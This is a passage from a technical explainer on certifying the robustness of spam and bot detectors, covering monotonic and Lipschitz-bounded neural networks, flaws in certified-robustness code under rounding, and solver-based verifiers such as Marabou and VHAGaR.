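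The losses are small, but the requirements were easier to meet than those in the 2021 experiments. Each ensemble had to satisfy only one property, and Calzavara and colleagues tested stability on only one feature per dataset (the number of daily tweets for accounts and the total number of tweets for links). Chen and colleagues required stability for all eight low-cost account features.

Small neighbourhood is a particularly weak requirement for links, so it is not surprising that enforcing it reduced detection performance so little. Its constants there are ε = 1.5 and c = 10, so the score may move by as much as 15 when every feature changes by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Only links with a predicted spam probability above 99.9999% are certain to keep their label after such a change.

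The design of these ensembles might nevertheless make a global guarantee of stability easy to compute. The large-spread condition allows only one tree to test the chosen feature, so changing that feature can move the total score by at most the difference between the highest and lowest leaf values in that tree. If the leaves range from −1.5 to 2, for example, the score can move by at most 3.5, whichever account the spammer starts from. Computing this bound requires no solver. Calzavara and colleagues leave global properties to future work, and the argument does not extend so easily to changes in several features or to the high-confidence property.

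### How much the old accounts can tell us

The accounts may be too easy to classify. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trained very small decision trees on 11 bot-detection datasets. On the honeypot accounts, a tree using at most two yes-or-no tests per account was 91% accurate. The detection rates above imply an accuracy of about 92% for Chen and colleagues' ordinary detector and about 90% for their verified one. The small tree isn't necessarily the better detector, because its training put no extra weight on avoiding false alarms. But its accuracy suggests that the honeypot dataset is a poor test of sophisticated methods.

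The account's creation date was one of the tree's most important features. Hays and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the data was collected. The honeypots gathered active spam accounts over about eight months, and few of these were old because Twitter suspends many spam accounts quickly. The genuine users came from a general sample and could have joined at any time. A detector can therefore separate the two groups partly by learning when the spam was collected.

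This could make the loss from the guarantees look smaller than it is. Age is a high-cost feature, so stability and high confidence do not limit its influence. Monotonicity only requires that the detector never rate an account as more suspicious for being older, which fits these data well. When the other properties restrict the low-cost features, the detector can rely on age and lose little accuracy. On a platform where many spammers use old accounts they bought or stole, age would be less informative, and the same restrictions would probably lead to a loss of more than 5.4 points.

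The results may also not transfer to other accounts. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on nine of the other datasets, using only simple counts such as followers and tweets, and tested it on the honeypot data. It was 56% accurate, little better than guessing. They concluded that detectors trained on such datasets often learn how the accounts were selected rather than lasting differences between bots and people.

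Chen and colleagues divided their accounts into training and test sets at random, so both sets come from the same months and the same honeypots. This is a fair way to compare two detectors, but it does not test drift, the change in accounts over time. The five properties would still hold for accounts from a later year, but the two detection rates could fall by very different amounts. The verified detector's rate might fall less, because it depends less on habits that spammers can easily change, or more, because it has fewer features to rely on.

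The drop in detection also depends on the constants. The five-property detector lost 5.4 points with a stability constant of 8 and a confidence threshold of 98%, its only setting. To choose between looser and stricter limits, a defender would need to know the detection rate at each level of protection, preferably from detectors trained on one year's accounts and tested on the next.

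## Can a neural network be built so that the property always holds?

Training that only penalises violations, as DL2 does, usually does not remove all of them. For some properties, an engineer can avoid this by restricting the network's structure so that it has the property whatever weights it learns, and training then needs no search for violations. Such designs exist for monotonicity and for limits on the Lipschitz constant.

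### Non-negative weights

A layer of a neural network takes the outputs h of the previous layer and computes

σ(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the neuron function, such as ReLU. If no weight in any layer is negative and σ never decreases, the network is monotonically increasing in every feature.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof for a network with one input, and the same argument works for several. Take two inputs with x ≤ x′ in every feature, and suppose that the outputs of some layer are in the same order, h(x) ≤ h(x′). Multiplying both sides by non-negative weights and adding the same constants preserves the order, so

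Wh(x) + b ≤ Wh(x′) + b.

Applying σ preserves it again. The order therefore passes from the input through every layer to the score.

A spam detector's score should rise with some features and fall with others, but for many features it can move either way. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a scheme by Runje and Shankaranarayana that marks each feature with 1, −1 or 0. In the first layer, weights on features marked 1 cannot be negative, weights on features marked −1 cannot be positive, and weights on features marked 0 can have either sign. All later layers have non-negative weights. For the Twitter accounts, age and followers would get −1, the four features that must not lower the score would get 1, and the other nine would get 0.

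The restriction excludes some networks that are monotonic anyway. The toy network from earlier,

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

has a weight of −1 on x₂. But for inputs between 0 and 1 its output is the larger of 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, which never falls when x₂ rises.

### What ReLU cannot express

A more serious restriction is that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can approximate only convex functions, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. ReLU is convex and never decreases, so stacking layers of it with non-negative weights keeps the whole network convex.

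This excludes some ordinary spam rules. Let x₁ again be the share of tweets with links and x₂ be how new the account is, and suppose an account is spam only if both are above 0.5. The accounts at (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are benign, while the one halfway between them, at (0.7, 0.7), is spam. A convex score that is negative at both benign accounts must also be negative at their midpoint. A network with a convex score therefore cannot learn this rule, however large it is. A logic ensemble can express the rule in one clause with two tests.

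### Recovering the missing functions

An old remedy is to replace ReLU with an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. According to Sartor and colleagues, this slows training, because the gradient almost vanishes where the curve is flat, and it bounds the network's output, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond the training data.

Another remedy is to mix neuron shapes. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirror image, min(0, x), is flat on the right. Together they can form a step:

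s(x) = max(0, 1 + min(0, 10x − 5.5)).

This is 0 up to x = 0.45 and 1 from x = 0.55. The score

max(0, s(x₁) + s(x₂) − 1) − 0.5

is then −0.5 at both benign accounts and 0.5 at the spam account, as the rule requires. All the weights are non-negative, and the constants may have either sign. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers with alternating shapes are enough to approximate any monotonic function. The scheme of Runje and Shankaranarayana used three shapes, and this result suggests that one of them is unnecessary.

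They also proved that ReLU alone is enough if all the weights are non-positive and there are four layers. Each layer before its ReLU reverses the order of its inputs, and an even number of reversals restores it. Such a network is awkward to train, however. If the constants start at zero and all the features are positive, every neuron in the first layer outputs zero and the gradient vanishes. Sartor and colleagues therefore use a layer that allows weights of both signs:

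W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Raising x lowers σ(−x), and the negative weight turns that fall into a rise.

Min-max networks take minimums and maximums of weighted sums. For example, the score min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 is negative at both benign accounts and positive at the spam account. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a version with several branches. A typical branch takes the largest of several sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotonic network. The score is the smallest branch output. The paper proves that this design is monotonic and can approximate any monotonic function.

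Lattice networks store values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. With two features there are four corners. If three have the value −1 and the corner (1, 1) has the value 1.2, the interpolated score is

2.2x₁x₂ − 1,

which is −0.12 at the benign accounts and about 0.08 at the spam account. The score is monotonic as long as the stored values never fall along an edge of the grid, which is easy to enforce in training. But a grid for 15 features has at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 corners, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

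A network can also learn the slope of the score instead of the score itself. If x is the monotonic feature and z stands for all the others, the score is

F(x, z) = b(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt,

where g is a network whose output is always positive. F then rises with x for every z, and g can have any weights. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the method to a 2019 network by Wehenkel and Louppe.

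The proof applies to the exact integral, which software usually only estimates. Suppose g drops from 1 to 0.1 at t = 0.45, and the program estimates the integral from 0 to x as x times the value of g at x/2. The estimate falls from 0.8 at x = 0.8 to 0.1 at x = 1, although the true integral rises. A finer estimate makes such errors smaller.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, avoid the integral. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has a learnable curve on each connection. They define each coefficient of a curve as the previous one plus e^ω, where training can set ω to any number. Since e^ω is always positive, the coefficients always increase, so the curve does too.

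The last remedy is to train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotonic, as Liu and colleagues did in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). This doesn't restrict the weights, but the check may be very slow. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. The proof turns the formula into a network with an extra input, and the network is monotonic in that input exactly when the formula has no solution.

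### Which monotonic network is most accurate?

Sartor and colleagues compared several designs on standard datasets, and some of their results are below. The fuel-use column gives squared error, so lower is better, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Design | Reoffending | Loan default | Heart disease | Fuel use of cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped neurons | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
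| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Mixed neuron shapes (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Trained, then certified | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |
| Based on a Lipschitz bound | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 |
| Weights of both signs (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |

On the reoffending and loan data, the oldest design is within 0.2 percentage points of the best, but the choice of design matters more on the other two datasets. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025), however, reports inadequate results for plain networks with positive weights on most of its six datasets. The two comparisons may have used different neuron functions or tuning.

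In the newer comparison by Krasnov and colleagues, no network was best on every task. Theirs was the most accurate on reoffending and loans, but by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A smoothed min-max network was 1.7 points better on heart disease and 1.4 points better on chest X-rays, so a modest change can evidently make an old design competitive again.

These tables mostly compare monotonic networks with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy a network loses by being monotonic. For boosted trees that predict credit default, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured an average loss in AUC of 0.6–0.9%. The loss was 2.4% on data about Polish bankruptcies and only 0.1–0.2% on the largest datasets. These results may not apply to neural networks.

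Making a network monotonic can also improve its accuracy if the true relationship is monotonic. Krasnov and colleagues generated data from an increasing function of four inputs. The median squared error was 105 for an ordinary Kolmogorov-Arnold network and 0.01 for their monotonic one.

The design in the table that uses a Lipschitz bound comes from Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023). Suppose a network's output g(x) changes by at most λ when feature j changes by one unit. Then

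g(x) + λxⱼ

never falls when xⱼ rises, because the added term rises at least as fast as g can fall. The method requires a network with a known limit on how fast its output changes.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Such a limit is easy to compute one layer at a time. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, using ordinary Euclidean length. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the first layer's weighted sums are at most ‖W₁‖d apart. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so it cannot increase the distance. The next layer multiplies the distance by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on, which gives

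L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

In the toy network, the first layer turns a change (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). The squared length of the result is

(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²),

so the norm is √2. The second layer adds its two inputs, and its norm is also √2. The bound on L is therefore √2 · √2 = 2.

If each input changes by at most 0.1, the Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.1 · √2 ≈ 0.14, so the output moves by at most 2 · 0.14 ≈ 0.28, compared with 0.2 from the earlier direct calculation. The bound of 2 is exact for Euclidean distance, since raising x₁ alone can raise the output twice as fast. The extra 0.08 comes from allowing a change of 0.14 in x₁ alone, which the limit of 0.1 per input rules out.

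If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any input, each layer of the toy network has a norm of 2, and the product is 4, which allows a change of 0.4. Leino and colleagues likewise found the product too loose for this distance and used Euclidean distance.

The product can also be a loose bound for Euclidean distance. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite. The network returns its input unchanged, so L is 1, but each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers usually train networks for which the product is small and reasonably close to the exact constant.

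### Rejecting inputs with small margins

Leino and colleagues used this bound to build a network that rejects uncertain inputs. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, let Kᵢ be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and let j be the class with the highest score. The network adds an output ⊥ with the score

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε).

If this exceeds yⱼ, the network rejects the input. It returns the label j only if

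yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every other class i.

Moving an accepted input by at most ε lowers the score of class j by at most Kⱼε and raises the score of class i by at most Kᵢε, so class j still scores higher than class i.

This proves local robustness at every accepted input. It also gives a global guarantee, but with a different radius. Leino and colleagues proved that the network built with radius ε/2 is ε-globally-robust. The factor of two comes from the earlier midpoint argument.

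For the toy spam detector, the class scores are F for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", with Lipschitz constants of 2 and 0. To make it globally robust at a Euclidean distance of 0.2, we build it with a radius of 0.1. It rejects every account whose score is between −0.2 and 0.2. The account at (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.6 and keeps its malicious label. The detector rejects both the account at (0.55, 0.4) and the one at (0.45, 0.3), which have different labels and are 0.14 apart. If accounts were spread evenly over all possible inputs, it would reject 28% of them.

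Training needs little modification. The label ⊥ is never correct in the training data, so every rejection counts as an error, and the network learns larger margins and smaller Lipschitz constants. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the product bound was 15.8, and a search found that the true constant was at least 11.0. If it were exactly 11.0, using it in place of the product bound would raise the share of images certified and correctly classified from 58% to about 64%.

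Leino and colleagues proved that for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, there is another classifier that gives those inputs the same labels and can certify them all with a single constant for the whole input space. The original network may be steep in one region and flat in another, but the new classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

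The main advantage is speed, because once the constants are computed, the network certifies an input in the same pass that classifies it. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds and 42 minutes for two earlier methods. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took more than ten hours.

### Layers that never increase distance

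Later designs limit the norm of every layer to at most 1, so L is also at most 1. In the toy network, dividing both weight matrices by √2 achieves this. It halves the scores and leaves every certified distance unchanged.

Brau and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. Some add a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards norm 1, but the resulting norm is only approximately 1. Others train an unconstrained matrix and then convert it into one with a norm of at most 1, for example by dividing it by its norm. The newest adjust the weights only in ways that preserve the norm.

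ReLU is a poor choice here too. A network can compute the absolute value as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

but both layers have a norm of √2, so the product is 2 although the true constant is 1. With both norms limited to 1, the same network can produce only |x|/2. Many designs therefore use neurons that sort their inputs or take absolute values. ReLU also works if each layer adds its result to its input, since Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that such networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a single output.

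Attention layers, which language models rely on, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form, so a detector that reads tweets with a language model cannot simply use the product bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network that uses these layers, with certified distances comparable to those of other image classifiers.

### Certified accuracy since 2021

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached a verified-robust accuracy (also called certified accuracy) of 95.7% on handwritten digits for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.3. The table shows the progress since then on harder images, comparing their results with those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose largest networks have about two billion parameters.

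| Images | Largest change | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 58.4% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 36/255 | – | 81.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | 22.4% |

The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7% of images correctly without certification, and requiring a certificate lowers that figure by 11 points. Part of the improvement comes from more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%.

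The certified changes are very small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over them moves each by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. High certified accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would perform against a spammer who rewrites a whole timeline.

### From proofs to running code

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In float32, a common format for neural networks, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.02 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.02.

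Errors in the certifying program are another danger. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published. One made the program compute much too small a Lipschitz constant when one layer had tiny weights and the next had large ones. For a digit classifier they built to exploit this flaw, the program reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another made the program certify any input whose class scores were all equal. The third was that rounding could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero.

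Tobler and colleagues also objected to the power method, the usual way of computing a spectral norm. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector grows, so its estimates approach the norm from below. For example, a matrix that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged has a norm of 2, but starting from (1, 1), the first two estimates are 1.58 and 1.96. If the program stopped at 1.58, an input with a margin of 0.6 would get a certified distance of 0.38 instead of 0.30.

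Their certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, giving 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for the same matrix. Stopping early therefore makes the certified distance too short but never too long. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On handwritten digits, it certified 95.74% of test images for changes of up to 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code.

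So far, the certifier handles only a simple type of ReLU network without added constants. This restriction has little effect on digit recognition, but on CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy was 36%, compared with about 78% for the best unverified systems at the time.

Even an error-free certifier can be wrong about a network whose arithmetic is rounded. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that the verified certifier had certified even though a change of length 0.000002 or less altered their labels. At the usual distances, he found no such failure for any ordinary test image, because rounding errors were tiny and most images had more margin than they needed. An earlier study, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), found a failure for an unaltered test image within that image's computed certified distance.

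Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the output, and the network was still 98.33% accurate. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were wrong, because another image within the certified distance got a different label. Murray used the same trick on CIFAR-10 and refuted 7.9% of the certificates. The risk is probably small for a platform that trains its own detector, but a platform that downloads one from a stranger should take it seriously.

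Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical, so the running program has no finite Lipschitz constant, and using a larger one would not help. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified distance, and requires a margin that also covers this. He tested the method on images and on 500,000 cases of tabular data from particle physics. Certified accuracy fell only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof checker verified the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

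Monotonic networks are less vulnerable to rounding. Rounding to the nearest number a computer can store may make two different values equal, but it never reverses their order. So although rounding may make its scores slightly wrong, a ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotonic when a computer runs it, as long as no number overflows and the program always adds in the same order.

### Distance and cost

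A Lipschitz guarantee protects only against changes that are small by the chosen distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255. When an attack could change every pixel value in an image by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy fell to 21.0%, compared with about 35% for networks designed for that kind of change.

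Account features make the distance harder to choose. A certified distance large enough to cover a timeline padded with harmless tweets also covers accounts with a completely different age and following. The network must then give all these accounts the same label or reject them.

Scaling each feature by the cost of changing it could help. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate only needs a suitable distance, so the inputs don't have to be images and the distance doesn't have to be an ordinary norm. They cite a text classifier that measures its certified distance in edits. For accounts, the distance could be the total amount a spammer spends on changing the features.

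Suppose it costs $1 to move the link share x₁ in the toy detector across its whole range, and $10 to do the same for newness, x₂. The score changes by at most 2 per dollar spent on x₁ and 0.1 per dollar spent on x₂, so L is 2 per dollar. The account with a score of 0.6 is then safe from any spammer who spends less than

0.6 / 2 = $0.30.

If an engineer trained a new detector with a limit of 0.1 per dollar, an account with the same score would be safe up to $6. Links could move the score by only 0.1 in total, while newness could move it by 1, so the detector would have to rely mainly on the features that are expensive to fake.

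Prices don't always rise in proportion to a feature's value. For example, user names become expensive only when they are very short, so the engineer could replace the length of the name with an estimate of its market price. A distance also treats increases and decreases alike, so monotonicity is still useful for features that are cheaper to raise than to lower.

Scaling fails for features that are free to change, because any finite limit per dollar then means that they cannot affect the score at all. That amounts to deleting them, which greatly reduced the detection of spam links in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Limiting their total effect is more suitable, and a network can do this by design:

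F(x) = A(high-cost features) + (c/2) · tanh(B(all features)).

A and B can be any networks, and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. If only low-cost features change, A's output stays the same and the score changes by less than c. The score is therefore stable with respect to all the low-cost features together.

With c = 3.89, an account with a spam probability of at least 98% keeps its malicious label even if the spammer changes all eight low-cost features. The 2021 detector has no such guarantee. The drawback is that the high-cost features alone must contribute more than 1.94 to the score of every account protected this way, so if spammers buy old accounts with many followers, those accounts may never reach the 98% threshold.

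## How can a solver check all pairs of inputs to a trained network?

A verifier can take a trained network's weights and search for a pair of inputs that violates a global robustness property, as Chen and colleagues' verifier does for rule ensembles. This search is unnecessary for networks that are monotonic or Lipschitz-bounded by design, but many trained networks were not built this way, and replacing them may be impractical.

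### Two copies of one network

Most neural network verifiers can only check properties of a single run. Self-composition gets around this limit by making a second copy of the network, with the same weights but its own variables, and treating the two copies as one larger network whose input is the pair (x, x′). A pair that violates a two-safety property of the original network is then a single input that violates a property of the larger one. The technique comes from research on information flow in ordinary programs.

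The verifier then writes down what a violation would look like. For the (ε, δ) property, this is

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, and F(x′) − F(x) > δ.

As with rule ensembles, a solver then looks for values that meet these constraints and fit both copies of the network. Any solution is a counterexample to the property. If no solution exists, the property holds for every pair of inputs.

According to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, Reluplex used two copies of a network in 2017 to bound how far the network's outputs can change. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues extended Reluplex's successor, Marabou, to check properties that depend on confidence.

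### One ReLU in four inequalities

Another way to describe the copies is a mixed-integer program, which works like the integer program for rule ensembles except that some variables can be any real number. Let h be a neuron's weighted sum and z = max(0, h) its output. Suppose the verifier has already worked out that h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. An encoding that Tjeng and colleagues published in 2019 adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires

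z ≥ 0,  z ≥ h,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ h − l·(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z to equal h, and the first then means that h cannot be negative. If a is 0, the first and third force z to be 0, and the second then means that h cannot be positive. The variable a therefore shows whether the neuron is on or off. A neuron whose sum cannot change sign doesn't need this variable.

With n on/off variables, a network has up to 2ⁿ patterns. Two copies have 2n variables and up to

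2²ⁿ = (2ⁿ)²

patterns, so doubling the neurons can square the number. For 15 neurons, it rises from 32,768 to about 1.1 billion. Many of these patterns are impossible, because they contradict the weights or the link between the copies, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of on/off variables.

### The exact answer for the toy network

In the toy network,

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

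the first neuron's sum is never negative, so it needs no on/off variable. The second neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1, which gives

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x₁ − x₂,  z ≤ a,  z ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a.

The second copy has the same inequalities with primed variables. To find the largest output change when each input may move by 0.1, the solver maximises

(x₁′ + x₂′ + z′) − (x₁ + x₂ + z).

A solver usually begins by letting a and a′ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but the answer too high. Here it gets 0.7, for example by moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) with a′ = 0.5 and z′ = 0.5. The real neuron would output 0 at (0.6, 0.6).

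The solver then splits the problem into two cases:

- If a′ = 1, the changed input has an output of 2x₁′. The original output is at least 2x₁, because z ≥ x₁ − x₂. The increase is therefore at most 2(x₁′ − x₁) ≤ 0.2.
- If a′ = 0, the changed input has an output of x₁′ + x₂′. The original output is at least x₁ + x₂, so the increase is again at most 0.2.

Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) raises the real output from 1.0 to 1.2, so 0.2 is the exact maximum. Multiplying the norms of the layers, with distance measured the same way, gave a bound of 0.4. This method of splitting and bounding, called branch and bound, often avoids checking most of the patterns. In this example, the solver never had to set a to 0 or 1.

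### Confidence as a probability

Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU or the maximum of several numbers. Softmax contains exponentials, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with an approximation. They started from the fact that the probability of class i is

g(zᵢ − ln Σ e^(zⱼ)),

where g is the S-shaped function that converts a two-class score into a probability, and the sum runs over the rival classes j. With n classes, the logarithm lies between the highest rival score and that score plus ln(n − 1). They used the upper end, which amounts to assuming that every rival is as strong as the strongest one. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign in front of ln(n − 1), but their error bound is consistent with the correct one.)

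They also replaced the curve g with 35 straight segments that are never off by more than 0.005, and subtracted this error so that the approximate confidence is never too high. It can be too low by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2 · 0.005.

Suppose there are three classes, and the winner leads one rival by 0.35 and the other by a very large margin. The true confidence is 59%, but the approximation treats both rivals as if they trailed by 0.35 and gives about 41%.

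To certify a threshold, Athavale and colleagues lower it by the largest possible error and check the approximate network there. Their theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 50%, so the error limits which thresholds they can certify:

| Classes | Largest error | Lowest threshold the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.51 | None |

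Approximating softmax introduces almost no error for a spam detector, which has only two classes. If the detector outputs a single score, an engineer can avoid softmax, because a probability of 98% always corresponds to a score of 3.89.

Marabou also cannot express the condition "the labels differ", so Athavale and colleagues ran a separate search for each label. In each search, they looked for a pair of inputs where the first copy of the network assigns that label with enough confidence and the second copy assigns a different one.

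A network that passes at one threshold also passes at every higher one, so a binary search can find the lowest passing threshold. The search tests 50% first. If the network fails, the search tests 75%, and then keeps halving the remaining range until it has narrowed the threshold down to within five percentage points. For the credit-risk network, the search took 45 seconds to arrive at 75%.

### Results on four small networks

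The four networks predict outcomes from records about people. Athavale and colleagues report that each has up to 50 neurons, but in their 2026 paper they give the largest as 15 ReLU neurons.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 71% | Counterexamples below 70%, proof above 75% |
| Income above $50,000 | 77% | Proof above 50% |
| Reoffending | 74% | Proof above 50% |
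| Passing the bar exam | 94% | Proof above 50% |

The proofs for the last three networks took 50 seconds or less each, but they may show less than they seem to. With two classes, nearly every input has a confidence above 50%. A proof at that threshold therefore nearly requires all close pairs to have the same label, which is possible only if the classifier gives every input the same label. Unless the proofs cover only very small changes, the income and bar-exam networks must give almost the same answer to everyone with the same categorical features. Their accuracy does not rule this out, because a network that always gives the more common answer can be right most of the time.

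Proving a property can take much longer than finding a counterexample, because the solver has to rule out every pattern instead of stopping at the first violation. In the fairness check at 99% for the reoffending network, Marabou took 26 seconds to find two defendants who differed in ethnicity and received different labels. It took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists above 99.9%.

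Because of the approximation, the same check leaves a range of confidence levels unresolved. The real network's confidence on the pair was only 96.9%, so the pair does not disprove fairness at 99%, and whether fairness holds remains open up to 99.9%.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues tested the older tool on larger networks, with a two-hour limit per check. On a particle-physics network with 80 ReLU neurons and five classes, it reported false counterexamples at thresholds from 60% to 90% and ran out of time at 99%. It also ran out of time on the asymmetric property for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU neurons. On the activity-recognition network, which has 500 ReLU neurons, it ran out of memory on every check.

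They blame the false counterexamples on the softmax approximation, which their new tool replaces with a simpler condition. If a class has a probability above τ, its score must exceed every rival's by more than

ln(τ / (1 − τ)),

which is 2.2 for a threshold of 90%. The condition is linear and misses no confident input. It also admits some less confident ones: with five classes, an input can meet the 90% condition with a confidence of only 69%. The tool therefore runs each suspected counterexample through the real network before reporting it.

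*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) combines the 2024 definition with self-composition for networks made of logic gates. These networks take binary codes as inputs, so the allowed change in a numerical feature is a whole number of steps.

### Searching for the highest margin that can fail

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by measuring confidence as a margin, which is just a difference between scores. Their verifier, VHAGaR, computes the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest margin that guarantees an unchanged label. A solver cannot directly handle a condition that must hold "for all x" over a continuous range, so they turn the problem around:

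maximise margin(x), where x′ is an allowed change of x and class(x′) ≠ class(x).

The solver finds the highest margin at which the label can still change. The minimal bound is that margin plus the smallest step the computer can represent.

In the toy spam detector, an account's score is the network's output minus 1. If each feature may move by 0.1, the bound for malicious accounts is 0.2. An account that scores 0.2 or more keeps its label, while some accounts just below 0.2 can become benign. If a spammer may instead set the share of tweets with links to any value, no score guarantees that an account keeps its label. The account at (1, 0.5) has the highest possible score, 1, but removing all its links moves it to (0, 0.5), where it scores −0.5 and becomes benign.

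Because the solver computes a number rather than a yes or no, it can still give a useful range for the bound if it runs out of time. Every counterexample it finds raises the lower limit of that range. The relaxed problems, in which on/off variables may be fractions, provide the upper limit, and this limit falls as the solver splits more cases.

### Fewer patterns and a head start

VHAGaR shortens the search by finding relations that must hold between matching neurons in the two copies. Suppose the allowed change is to blacken one pixel of an image. A first-layer neuron that isn't connected to this pixel has the same value in both copies, so the pair needs only one on/off variable. A first-layer neuron with a positive weight on the pixel can't have a higher value for the changed image than for the original, so it can't be off for the original and on for the changed image.

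The verifier uses the signs of the weights to carry these relations from layer to layer. When the signs don't determine the order, it can solve two smaller problems to find the smallest and largest difference between the two neurons. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give an example with 16 pixels and six hidden neurons. Blackening one pixel leaves three neurons equal in both copies and the other three in a fixed order, which reduces the number of possible patterns from 2¹² = 4,096 to at most 2³ · 3³ = 216.

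VHAGaR also runs an adversarial attack on the network before the solver starts. It searches for both an input and a change that alters the input's label, whereas an ordinary attack starts with a given input and searches only for the change. VHAGaR begins with up to 10,000 inputs, chosen from the dataset and from random images so that their margins vary widely. It then uses gradients to adjust both the inputs and the changes, looking for inputs with a high margin whose labels still change.

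The best successful input gives the solver a lower limit, which lets it skip every case that cannot exceed that limit. If a neuron is on in more than 95% of the successful inputs, the solver starts with that neuron set to on, and if it is off in more than 95%, the solver starts with it set to off. These starting values are only hints, so a wrong one may slow the solver but cannot make the result false.

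### How tight the limits are

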